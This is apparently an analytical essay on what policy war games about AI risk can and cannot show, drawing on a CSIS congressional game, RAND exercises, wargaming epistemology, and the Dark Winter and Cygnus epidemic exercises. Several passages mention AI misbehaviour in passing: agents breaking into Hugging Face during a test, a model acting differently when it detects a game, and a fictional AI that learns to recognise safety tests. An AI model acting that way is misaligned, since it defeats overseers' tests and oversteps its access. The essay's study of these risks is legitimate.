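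The designers conclude that an adaptive attacker will seek out whatever the defenders neglect. This is plausible, but the rules make that result hard to avoid. Suppose each side has 30 tokens, and Red Kraken places its tokens after seeing where the members put theirs, as the designers' account suggests. If the members put three tokens on each of ten targets, Red Kraken needs six to win one, so it can win five. If they put six on half the targets and none on the rest, it can win the five empty ones with three tokens each and still have enough to win a sixth. The members can choose which targets to lose, but either way they lose about half. The game was more informative about the order in which an attacker trained on Chinese methods might choose its targets.

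The designers also say that the exercise demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. But it showed only that they, as experts on the subject, found the agent's behavior convincing. To show that it can mimic Beijing, they would have to compare its moves with Chinese decisions that were not in its training material. They recommend that Congress fund more games with such agents and work with think tanks like CSIS to test draft laws against them. This may be good advice, but CSIS would benefit if Congress followed it.

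### What McCaul took away

McCaul, a former chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, led the members' participation and has said the most about it. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), published three days later, he concludes that now is the time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race" because the risks of falling behind are too great.

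He could hardly have learned this from the game. According to the designers, the members decided where to put tokens, but not how fast the United States should develop AI. The designers also didn't compare a game in which America was far ahead with one in which it was level. CSIS's notice says that the exercise would examine what happens if China obtains AI on the level of Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, so China's success was part of the set-up. Before play began, McCaul told the room that China was three to five months behind. In the later statement, he said that it was "no longer months behind". He may have been speaking loosely, but the game gave him no new evidence about China's abilities.

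McCaul had also held similar views for some time. In January 2025, he called it frightening that China could plant malicious software in American infrastructure and turn it off at will, according to Medill on the Hill's *Witnesses lawmakers stress cybersecurity threats from American adversaries in House hearing* (2025). Six weeks before the game, the House Committee on Homeland Security published a hearing summary titled *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Anthropic had also given committee members a live demonstration of Mythos in May.

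Some of McCaul's other remarks are better evidence that he learned something, because they are more specific than the call for a lead. After spending an afternoon playing against an AI agent trained to act as a foreign power, he told the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity, which the committee quotes, that he wasn't sure whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents. He also wanted to explore including cyber weapons in American arms sales to other countries, and said that Taiwan was ill-prepared for such a fight. But nobody asked him about any of these points before the game, so he may already have held these views.

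Less is on record about the other members, and reporters had to leave before play began so that everyone could speak candidly. Privacy probably makes for a better game, because members of Congress can admit confusion without the press reporting it. It also means that outsiders know mainly what one enthusiastic participant and the designers chose to tell them.

### Belief and action

These exercises most clearly meet the first of the four tests of credibility, engagement. Senior people took part, and for some it was their second game. The China committee had already played a war game about Taiwan in April 2023, which the Taipei Times (2023) described as part of the committee's review of American policy towards China. Officials also produced detailed recommendations, which suggests they were paying attention.

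There is hardly any evidence on the second test, belief. A search found no survey that asked players in these exercises about AI before and after the game. Players' recommendations can't substitute for such a survey, because a player can propose a back channel to Beijing as a sensible response to a scenario she finds absurd. RAND's format asks players to represent the interests of their assigned office, so an official who has played the Treasury Secretary for two hours may have told RAND what a Treasury Secretary should want without revealing how worried she is about rogue AI.

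There is a little evidence on the third test, acceptance by people who didn't play. The newsletter writer who covered Cyber Surprise had not taken part, but he found the exercise worthwhile and concluded that defence planners may need to worry first about AI that automates cyberattacks. He already thought that AGI deserved more attention, so he was easy to persuade. A better test would be the reaction of an official who read the report as a routine part of her job.

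The joint investigation into Chinese AI models by two House committees isn't good evidence that the war game led policymakers to act. The committees' chairmen continued it on 31 July 2026, ten days after the game, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection*, but they had launched it in April. CSIS's recommendations after the game include support for a cybersecurity bill that was introduced in June, so a vote for it wouldn't show much either. More convincing evidence would be a new budget line for war games against AI agents, with a member of Congress explaining that he had played against one and wanted agencies to do the same. In Europe, it would be a ministry that adopted a threshold for declaring an AI crisis and attributed the decision to the game in which its officials couldn't agree on whether they were in one.

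### Opposite lessons

After an AI game, McCaul called for a decisive lead in the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came away from Intelligence Rising convinced that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They all took their games seriously, so we can't predict what lesson people will draw from a game just by knowing that they take it seriously.

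The two conclusions aren't strictly contradictory. A country with a long lead could slow down and test its systems, while one with a rival close behind might not dare to. But trying to build a long lead might make the rival speed up. Mitre describes this problem in his interview. A crash programme to build AGI makes sense if all that matters is being first, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI, but it might let China or another country get ahead. A player can easily learn about only half of this problem if the scenario contains only one of the dangers.

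RAND's games show how much players' responses depend on the scenario. In Robot Insurgency, the same players considered confronting China if it had launched the attack and cooperating with it if an AI had. In the Cyber Surprise scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built an AI that quickly repairs software flaws, and the United States begins to lose its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks and factories, and the evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove its guilt. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before losing it, and some suggested stealing the AI. The two games had different players, so the comparison isn't controlled. But both groups came from much the same circles and sat on the same fictional committee, and the change of threat is an obvious explanation for their different responses.

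The only danger in the House game was one that strengthens the case for a lead. Red Kraken did what Beijing wanted throughout, and in the designers' account no AI on either side escaped control. Yet their account opens with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during a test that month. The news probably came too late to change the game, but it would have suggested a very different third move.

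The roles players are given also matter. The members of Congress and the players in Robot Insurgency all played the American side, so nobody had to decide how China would respond to an American push for a decisive lead. Red Kraken's task was to choose targets, and the designers mention no way for it to make or accept an offer. But in Intelligence Rising, some players act as China's leaders, and each turn covers two years, so one side's push for a lead has time to provoke the other. The European officials faced a different problem because they depended on a company they couldn't check. None of their priorities was to get ahead of another country, though that was a less natural answer because their enemies were criminals.

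RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game with a wider scope. In Tsunami, players see how national leaders might handle developing AGI and bringing it into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. The paper presents lessons about both how countries might behave and how to design such a game, and it makes sense to consider the two together. A Day After game begins after something has gone wrong, so it is suited to studying how officials respond to a crisis. A game about the years in which countries develop AGI can at least let players decide how hard to race and then show them a possible result.

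Prior views may also shape what players recommend. Everyone in a Day After game hears the same briefing, so if one player advised a more aggressive response than another, the scenario couldn't explain the difference. She might already believe that AGI would give a big advantage to whoever built it first. Designers' warnings against racing may also reflect their prior views. Intelligence Rising's designers, for example, wrote the rule that makes a good ending less likely when several teams deploy at once. People also come to oppose racing without playing a game. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race to AGI would endanger the United States, based on the history of nuclear rivalry.

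Players in RAND's games about the economy saw that adopting AI quickly enough to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could cause the United States to lose economic and political ground. They found no easy answer. Their dilemma is less useful to a politician than a call for the United States to lead in AI, but it is closer to the choice a real president would face.

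CSIS could test how much of McCaul's lesson came from its scenario by inviting the members back for a fourth move, in which an expert tells them that Beijing has lost control of its AI and that the AI is attacking ports in both countries. If the members began asking for a way to contact Beijing, as RAND's players did, the lesson had come largely from the scenario. If they still asked for a decisive lead, they had probably brought that view with them.

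## How good is a game's outcome as evidence about the world?

If the members of Congress came back for that fourth move, CSIS would learn how a few American politicians react to a fictional runaway AI, but not how likely a real AI is to escape human control or whether Beijing would help. A game's organisers can observe what the players do, but nearly everything the players react to comes from what a designer or facilitator already believed.

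In *Simulation and Society* (1969), John Raser, an early simulation researcher, proposed four criteria for judging whether a game is valid. They are easiest to understand when applied to the Northgate game.

- A game has psychological reality if players find the situation real enough to behave as they would in life. An official who bangs the table on hearing about the theft is a good sign.
- It has structural validity if its parts, and the connections between them, match those of the real system. The Northgate game has no board, investors or lawyers, so if such people can stop a release in reality, the game has the wrong structure.
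- It has process validity if events come about in the way they do in reality. Northgate's chief executive divides up her research teams alone in ten minutes. If a real company reached the same split after months of argument, the game would have the right result but the wrong process.
- It has predictive validity if it reproduces past events or correctly predicts later ones.

A game can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Dark Winter gripped its players, but its designers had probably chosen too high an infection rate. Predictive validity would be the most convincing of the four criteria, but it is hard to test because AI games mostly depict events that haven't happened. The pace of AI progress in Intelligence Rising turned out to be close to the real pace, but its designers had chosen it for its effect on players.

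### How the answer gets into the game

In 2000, the US Naval War College ran a large game about whether networked computers would help commanders by letting them decide faster. In the scenario, war was imminent and a slow response would be catastrophic. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. The commanders struck first and won an overwhelming victory, and the conclusion afterwards was that fast, networked command was highly beneficial. Rubel, who watched the game, rejects that conclusion in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) because he thought the national leadership was too unrealistic to support it.

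Rubel, who chaired the college's wargaming department when he wrote this, warned that games can produce "valid-looking garbage" and that sponsors have trouble telling it from insight. A game artifact, in his terms, is a result caused by a defect in the simulation. Some artifacts come from simple mistakes, such as an umpire looking up a battle in the wrong table. Artifacts like the one in 2000 are harder to notice because nobody breaks a rule. An AI game in which chief executives have ten minutes to decide and no board to answer to could make racing look natural for much the same reason.

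The facilitator is another source of artifacts. Some games use strict rules and tables to decide what happens, but in others umpires decide, and they often know what situation the game has to reach by the next move because the sponsor wants to study it. Rubel describes umpires who start from the situation they need and work backwards to events that could plausibly have led to it. He thinks this is acceptable in a game meant for discovery, but not in one meant to find out who would win. Suppose Northgate's facilitator needs AGI to exist by lunchtime because the afternoon is about treaties. The after-action report may then record that AGI arrived in 2033, even though she chose that date to fit the day's schedule.

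Downes-Martin (2013) goes further in *Adjudication*, arguing that the usual methods of adjudication become unreliable when a game is about a novel problem with little experience or data behind it, such as a regional nuclear war. One reason is that organisers treat the adjudicator as an impartial controller when she is really the dominant player. In the Northgate game, the theft was the most important event of the turn, and it happened because the facilitator put its chances at one in three. She had no data on how often spies steal AI systems. If she had said one in ten, the next turn would probably have started without the theft having happened.

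Downes-Martin also blames the habit of treating the players' decisions as a game's main output. If he is right, an after-action report should record the facilitator's rulings, and her reasons for them, as carefully as it records what the players did. Strict rules still require this kind of judgement, but the designer makes it by choosing the odds in advance, and outsiders can read the rules and object to them.

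Dice also make a game's outcome less reliable as evidence when a group plays only once. Rubel describes a class in which a small fleet destroyed a much larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, each with a one-in-five chance, which would happen about 3 times in 10,000. A student complained that they were playing a dice game, and Rubel sympathised, because one fluke had become the whole history of the war. Northgate's chief executive had a 17% chance of making her system safe with a single team, so the same decision would have looked wise in about one game in six.

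Players distort the outcome too. Rubel found that they tend to be more aggressive than real commanders. No lives are at stake, no subordinates are shouting at them about the danger, and they don't need to save forces for after the last move. In Cold War games, players often left ships full of troops exposed and lost them. A real admiral might make that mistake too, but umpires rarely note players' carelessness, so an analyst can't easily separate it from a real weakness in the plan.

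Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy and negotiation, raised a further difficulty in his 1996 chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, which a 2007 post on the blog A Horse of Peas summarises and quotes. A designer who uses a game to teach decision makers about a complex problem presumes that its structure contains an insight that is true, important and fairly lasting. She also presumes that, in practice, this insight matters at least as much as anything the players understand better than she does. But an official who has watched three technology bills die in committee may know why the treaty in the game would fail when the designer doesn't.

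### From 30% to 46%

These are reasons for caution, but they don't establish how much is needed. Suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that AI races tend to end in armed conflict, and then she plays one game that ends in war. How much should that result change her estimate?

How far a player should change her belief in a claim after a game ends in war depends on how much more often the game would end that way if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose she starts out thinking the claim is 30% likely, and the game would end in war 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. In 100 such cases, the claim would be true in 30, with 18 ending in war, and false in 70, with 21 ending in war. The claim is true in 18 of the 39 cases that end in war, so she should raise her estimate to about 46%. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so 40% and 20%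 would give the same answer.

But suppose the losing side in this game can win only by attacking, so 60% of games end in war whether or not the claim is true. Then 18 players see a war in worlds where the claim is true, and 42 see one in worlds where it is false. The claim is true for 18 of those 60 players, or 30%, so her estimate should stay at 30%, however memorable the war was.

Nobody knows the real percentages for any AI game, but the calculation is still useful because it makes us ask whether the game would have ended this way even if the claim were false. Facts about real AI races can affect a game's outcome only through the people who design or play it. The designer may have studied past arms races and written rules that reflect them, but then the player would learn more by asking for the studies. A former defence official who plays the game may react to falling behind as her old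 colleagues would, and that is harder to learn from a book.

Outcomes that the rules make unlikely can be more informative. Suppose rules that favour war lead to war in 90% of games if the claim is true and in 60% if it is false. Another war would raise the player's estimate only from 30% to 39%, while a peaceful ending would lower it to about 10%, because peace is four times as likely if the claim is false. An organiser could write down before play how often she expects each ending, so that readers can see which results surprised her.

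### Ten games with one facilitator

If the player played ten times and every game ended in war, her estimate of the chance of war would rise from 30% to 99.8%, provided each game was an independent observation that doubled the odds.

Ten games with the same rules and the same facilitator shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a given facilitator and set of rules lead to war either every time or never, and that a combination that always leads to war is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The player learns from the first game which kind of combination she has. The other nine could not have ended differently, so her confidence in the claim should stay at 46%.

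Most real games are somewhere in between. A formula that statisticians use for surveys of people in clusters, such as members of one household, also applies here. It treats *n* games as equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent games, where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from what the games have in common. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI games, but suppose the rules and the facilitator account for half of the variation. Ten games would then be equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent games. Forty-three games, the number in the Intelligence Rising study, would still be equivalent to fewer than two if they all shared one facilitator. Whatever the true figure, repeating the same game eventually stops helping, and the organiser has to bring in other facilitators and other designers' rules, preferably those of people who disagree with her.

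Counting results across different games can also mislead. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more games it appeared in. But the findings were mostly comments from senior experts, and the same experts repeated their opinions in game after game. Similar events can also have different causes. In a hypothetical example from Rubel, several ships of one type are sunk in each of two games, in one because the enemy got past their defences, and in the other because the umpires wanted to see how news of the losses would travel up the chain of command.

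People could easily make this mistake with AI games. China steals an American AI model in many games of Intelligence Rising and in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Players decide to attempt the theft in Intelligence Rising, whereas the AI Futures exercise begins after the theft has happened.

### Role-players against game theorists

Games have nevertheless done well in some forecasting experiments. The researcher Kesten Green gave people short, disguised accounts of real conflicts and a list of decisions the parties might have made. In one conflict, artists occupied a museum to demand government support. Some participants picked the decision they thought most likely. Others played the roles of the people involved and negotiated, and Green counted their decision as their forecast.

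In Green's first study, published in 2002, people using unaided judgement were right 28% of the time. Specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result also depends on others' choices, were right 37% of the time, and role-players 64%. Armstrong, in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, writes that role-playing reduced error by 44% compared with game theory, and that the improvement was consistent across the conflicts. Armstrong advocates role-playing and has published on it with Green, so he is not a neutral judge. But he argues that the study's biases favoured the game theorists, and that their small lead over unaided judgement may have been an illusion.

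Green's earlier conflicts may not have suited game theory. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, tested this with three new conflicts of types that game theory experts preferred, including an escalating confrontation between countries and a telecommunications takeover battle. The role-players still did best. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, compares the methods over eight conflicts. Game theorists and experts using their own judgement were right about 30% of the time, no better than chance. Experts who first thought of similar past conflicts beat chance, and role-players were right roughly 60% of the time.

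The role-players were students, which weakens the objection that players aren't the people they portray, at least for conflicts like these. Students who have never run a telecommunications company can still get annoyed at a low offer. Avin and colleagues, who cite this research in support of their own game, also mention an experiment in which Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Experts and novices both forecast badly, apparently because nobody can work out alone how several people will keep responding to one another. Armstrong and Parson both recommend role-play mainly for situations where the result depends on such responses, as it clearly does in an AI race.

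The evidence has limits even for ordinary conflicts. The role-players produced 105 forecasts about only eight conflicts, so the clustering problem applies here too. The 492 role-players worked in groups averaging nearly five people per forecast, while the game theorists worked alone, so some of the advantage may come from having more people think about the problem. The list of possible decisions also helped everyone, because whoever wrote it knew what had happened. The researchers who produced most of this evidence favour role-playing as a method.

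Players in an AI game have to guess what an unbuilt technology would do, and the facilitator may have to invent a theft and decide whether it worked. Green's studies required neither. His results lend some support to the part of the Northgate game in which the company signs a testing agreement and then conceals the result, because that part depends on how people deal with one another under pressure. But they don't support the claim that an AI will learn to recognise safety tests. Even where his results do apply, errors would accumulate from turn to turn.

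AI-game designers could run their own test by disguising a real dispute and having people who hadn't followed it play the parties. For example, they could use the dispute of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days, with players as the board, the staff and the investors. If most groups reinstated the chief executive, that would be some evidence of the game's predictive validity for conflicts inside a company. Testing the game on a few dozen such disputes would be better, but AI companies are young and there may not have been enough disputes yet.

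### Finding what nobody had planned for

A game can be useful even if its outcome is a poor forecast. Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, argues that the usual computer models and expert panels are poorly suited to some of the questions that a new problem raises. It may not be clear who matters, what choices they have or even what to ask, and analysts who settle these points too early can end up with precise answers to the wrong questions. His examples involve a few powerful players who respond to one another, as when the effect of an American carbon tax depends on how OPEC's oil exporters react. He suggests adding games and similar exercises to the usual methods, provided that people interpret the results cautiously.

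In the 1996 chapter, Parson considers games most valuable for prompting creativity and insight. He insists on a critical debrief, in which the players test the game against what they know and have as much standing as the designer to say it is wrong. On this view, an insight from a game is a suggestion that people still have to check.

People can sometimes check a game's lesson in five minutes. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which state emergency officials learned that they had to formally request federal help in a disaster. That was true whether or not the fictional disaster was realistic. In another game, officers discovered that none of the American military services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an airborne assault early in the scenario. Anyone could check this against the services' budgets.

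During the Japanese navy's game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a question came up about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was raiding Midway. The planners ignored it, and American carriers went on to do exactly that. Rubel considers this the real failure. Historians often cite a different episode as proof of arrogance, in which umpires put a Japanese carrier back into play after American bombers had sunk it. Rubel defends the umpires because the sinking came from an unlikely dice roll for high-level bombers, which rarely hit ships. The valuable product of the game was the question about an ambush, and its value didn't depend on how the dice fell.

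For this purpose, one play can be enough. A minister who believes that no sensible executive would hide a failed safety test should at least ask what would stop a real company from doing so after sensible players hide one in a game. The European officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises found that they had no agreed point at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Their ministries could confirm this by checking their own plans.

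But finding a gap doesn't show that it is worth filling, because that also depends on how likely the emergency is. Rubel suggests piecing together such findings from many games, without treating how often a gap appears as a measure of its importance.

### Games as experiments

Parson thought complex games unsuitable for most experiments because nobody can repeat them under controlled conditions. Some researchers have since tried to get round this with simpler games and many more groups. In 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported one of the largest attempts, in which 580 people played a game about nuclear weapons and hacking. Some teams could hack the rival's nuclear command systems and others couldn't, and some knew that their own systems were vulnerable. The vulnerable teams mostly didn't strike first, even though they risked losing their weapons by waiting.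 The researchers were more worried by teams that trusted their own hacking tools too much and became more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

A comparison like this protects against some artifacts. If players are too aggressive because no lives are at stake, they are probably too aggressive in every condition, so the difference between conditions may still be informative even if the overall level of aggression isn't. This doesn't work if the artifact affects one condition more than another. For example, players given an exciting new weapon might act on a reckless impulse that a real commander would suppress.

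The main obstacle is the number of groups needed. Suppose a law requiring companies to report failed safety tests reduces the share of Northgate games that end in disaster from 60% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, an organiser would need nearly 100 games with the law and as many without it. With four players in each game, that is almost 800 people. If she ran only ten games of each kind, she could easily miss the effect.

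Many games that claim to be scientific fall short, according to a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks. Its authors reviewed wargames described as "analytic", meaning built like experiments, and found that most lacked adequate statistics, allowances for bias or control groups. They blame limited resources and the difficulty of the task more than carelessness.

If students could stand in for officials, large experiments would be much cheaper. Green's results are encouraging, and so is a 2022 review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, which found that political elites and ordinary people differed less in their responses to 162 experimental treatments than political scientists tend to assume. But most of those experiments were surveys, and neither Green nor Kertzer tested a crisis that depends on technical knowledge. A student playing a safety engineer may not know which of the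 company's assurances are false.

### Language models as players

Language models cost even less than students, and they can play hundreds of games in a few hours. The September article in War on the Rocks describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own goals, and they staged demonstrations with nuclear weapons but avoided war. The organisers then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. Finally the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

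Other researchers had led the organisers to expect escalation from the start. Kenneth Payne had found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute such behaviour to the models' training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. The new result suggests instead that the goals in the game matter more than the model's disposition. However, it rests on just a few runs of each of three versions of one game, and the authors acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also let players make up their own moves, while Payne's offered a menu.

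Even so, if one sentence about a country's goals can turn a settlement into a nuclear war, readers of a report on an AI-risk game need to know what instructions each player received and who wrote them. The same presumably applies to games with human players, who may also fight harder after reading that their side must prevail.

Running a language model a thousand times doesn't solve the problem of the ten games, because every run has the same biases. Comparing models at least shows that the biases exist. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for open-ended wargames that the CIA has tested with In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies. A small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned character wouldn't have, and a larger model did so less. An organiser who had used only the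 small model might have concluded that the crisis was easy to settle.

Researchers disagree about how well language models can play a character. Brennan and colleagues found that giving the models characters could change the course of a game considerably. But in 2024, Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues found that telling models the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Their study compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', with important differences in particular actions. Both teams used models that are now well out of date, so newer ones may do better.

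In November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the attachés and outside specialists recognised several of ChatGPT's moves as Russian, such as inventing a legal justification and keeping its underwater operations deniable. But they found it too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or acted out of wounded pride, partly because the organisers' instructions penalised escalation.

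Wolfe suggests giving future versions a profile of the Russian leader's temperament and appetite for risk. This would probably make the AI more convincing to the specialists, but partly because its instructions would contain their own view of Russia. If the specialists are wrong about Russia, the AI will be wrong in the same way, and they will still find it realistic. A stronger test would give the AI real crises and compare its decisions with what the governments did. The crises would have to have begun after the model's training ended, because otherwise its training data might include how they turned out.

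A language model could also play the AI in an AI-risk game. It would be a real, if weaker, example of what a human player can only imagine, and its moves would be some evidence about how that model behaves. But the model may be able to tell that it is in a game and may behave differently outside one. Northgate's engineers had the same worry about their safety tests.

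## Do governments act on the lessons of crisis games?

A government's response to a game does not show whether the game is good evidence about the world or has found a real gap. Most AI games are too recent to have a long record of effects, so older epidemic exercises are helpful here. Real emergencies followed three of them, which makes it possible to check what officials had done with the lessons.

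### Giving a game credit

Suppose a ministry plays the Northgate game in March, and in September it announces a law that makes AI companies report failed safety tests. A researcher who wanted to know whether the game influenced the law would start with the order of events. If officials already had a draft of the law in January, the idea can't have come from the game, although the game may have helped the draft along.

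The researcher would also want testimony or documents from the people who made the decision. A note from April in which the minister says the game changed her mind is stronger evidence than a speech she gives after the law has passed, when she may credit the game because it makes a good story. The note would be stronger still if it contained something that could only have come from the game, such as a figure the facilitator invented.

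The hardest part is ruling out other explanations. Perhaps newspapers revealed in June that a real company had hidden a failed test, and the ministry would have acted without the game. If neighbouring countries saw the same scandal, played no game and passed similar laws just as quickly, the game probably made little difference. Such clear comparisons are rare, so the researcher will often have to judge roughly how much the game contributed.

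### Dark Winter

The organisers of Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise of June 2001, wanted it to change policy. Its stated aims were to make senior national security experts more aware of the threat of a biological attack and to prompt action. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes how a group of scientists and security specialists had argued since the mid-1990s that the United States was dangerously vulnerable to such an attack. They had trouble convincing officials, partly because no mass biological attack had ever happened and partly because defence strategists weren't used to thinking about disease.

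The organisers chose players who knew how officials would react and whose conclusions current officials would find credible. Sam Nunn played the president, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, played the CIA director, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* also lists five journalists among the players, including reporters from the BBC and the New York Times.

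The game consists of three meetings of the National Security Council over two weeks. In the first, the players learn that smallpox has broken out in Oklahoma City. They have 12 million doses of vaccine, enough for about 4% of Americans. They have to choose between vaccinating only people near the known cases and vaccinating much more widely, but they don't know how large the attack was. By the second meeting, 1.25 million doses are left and crowds are fighting over them. The players argue about whether the president should take command of the National Guard from the states, some of which have begun to close their borders. By the end, the vaccine has run out. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths after 13 days.

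The organisers' own analysis, *Shining Light on Dark Winter*, says the players' decisions affected how the story developed. But Lakoff points out that no decision open to them could have prevented the disaster.

Dark Winter did very well on the third test of credibility, acceptance by people who did not play. They learned about the game from briefings and a documentary-style video. After watching the video, the chairman of a congressional committee asked his staff how the players had finally controlled the outbreak, and the staff told him that the players hadn't. Vice President Dick Cheney, homeland security chief Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress received briefings.

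### The vaccine order

In November 2001, five months after Dark Winter, the US government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine from the manufacturer Acambis for $428 million so that it would have enough for every American. The players had run out of vaccine in the game, but that alone doesn't show that the game led to the order.

According to the Center for Health Security, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had contracted with Acambis for 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine before the game. The game can't explain why the United States started making the vaccine again, but it might explain why the government later wanted so much more of it.

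The attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters that followed are an obvious alternative explanation for the larger order. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, reports that few people heard about Dark Winter at first, and that most of those who did weren't very alarmed. After September 11, Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*, published on 7 October, reports that Randy Larsen, one of the game's designers, had already met him at the White House. The attacks seem to have made officials interested in the game, and without them the tapes might have had little effect.

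But the attacks don't fully explain why the government bought smallpox vaccine. The hijackers used aircraft, and the letters contained anthrax, which smallpox vaccine doesn't prevent. Dark Winter could have directed officials' fear towards smallpox. So could the government's own biodefence experts, who had agreed at a meeting in 1999 that smallpox was the main biological threat to address. Cheney had been intensely interested in biological warfare since the Gulf War, and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, had published a novel about a smallpox epidemic in 1996, according to Scahill's *Germ Boys and Yes Men*, an article hostile to both men. They may have wanted to hear about Dark Winter because it depicted something they already feared.

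The available testimony doesn't settle whether Dark Winter influenced the vaccine order. Nunn and other players told Congress what the game had taught them, but they weren't the people who ordered the vaccine. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary at the time, cites Dark Winter in the notes to *Chapter 26* of his memoir, which suggests he considered it worth mentioning years later. A memo from autumn 2001 in which an official used the game to argue for a larger order would be much stronger evidence. Most likely, the attacks created the demand for action and Dark Winter was one of several influences that directed it towards smallpox.

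One federal programme matches the players' advice more closely. John Hamre, who came up with the idea for the exercise, told Congress that the country would need many more like it. In the early 2000s, the federal government paid for a nationwide programme of public health exercises, which RAND designed and ran for the CDC. But the sudden growth in biodefence spending may explain the programme just as well.

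### How many people does each patient infect?

While officials were absorbing the game's lesson, specialists disagreed about its assumption that each patient would infect ten others. Lakoff explains that the designers studied 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and took their rate from a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. They chose that rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely.

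Other researchers used much lower rates. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), a study led by CDC scientists, assumed that each patient would infect three others. A later model, *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, treated two to five as plausible for smallpox in the past.

The difference grows quickly. Suppose an attack infects 3,000 people and nobody tries to stop the disease. The third round of infections after the attack adds 3 million cases if each patient infects ten others, but 81,000 if each infects three.

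Meltzer and colleagues also estimated how much vaccine the country would need. They assumed that 100 people were infected at the start and that quarantine and vaccination began after 30 days, which led to 4,200 cases. In past outbreaks, health authorities had vaccinated a median of 2,155 people per case. Multiplying the two gives about 9 million doses, and a pessimistic version of the estimate gives about 29 million. They concluded that a stockpile of 40 million doses, the amount the CDC had already ordered, should be enough. Their paper came out at about the time the government ordered 155 million more.

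Even at the lower transmission rate, the existing stock of 7 to 12 million doses looks uncomfortably small, so the players were right to worry about the shortage whichever side was right about transmission. The rate matters more for deciding how much vaccine to buy and for judging whether quarantine and vaccination could have contained the outbreak. An attack that infected thousands of people at once would also need far more vaccine than Meltzer and colleagues' main estimate.

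The lower rates weren't certain either. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, notes that the rate depends on circumstances such as how many people have had the vaccine. By 2001, the United States had not routinely vaccinated against smallpox for almost thirty years. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 2004) argues that policymakers hadn't adequately considered a competent attack, which might use an engineered virus.

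*Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* reports that its experts found it much easier to agree on scenarios than on parameter ranges. It recommends sensitivity analysis, in which modellers change one assumption at a time to see how much the results change. Dark Winter's organisers could similarly have told Cheney and the committee chairman how the outbreak would have gone if each patient had infected three people. The officials could then have seen which lessons depended on the disputed number without settling the dispute themselves.

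### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, a British exercise held in October 2016, had much stronger official backing than Dark Winter. The government ran it, serving officials played it, and ministers discussed it afterwards. We also know an unusual amount about what happened to its lessons, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could compel people to hand over documents and give evidence. The main account is the inquiry's first report, *Module 1*, by its chair, Heather Hallett (2024).

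Cygnus was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 more deaths than usual. More than 950 people took part over three days, including staff from 13 government departments, the health service and six prisons. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the committee that manages national emergencies.

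The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into care homes, for example, but players weren't sure the homes could cope. The report's central conclusion was that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A committee of ministers discusses pandemic influenza with the prime minister, Theresa May, and then never meets again |
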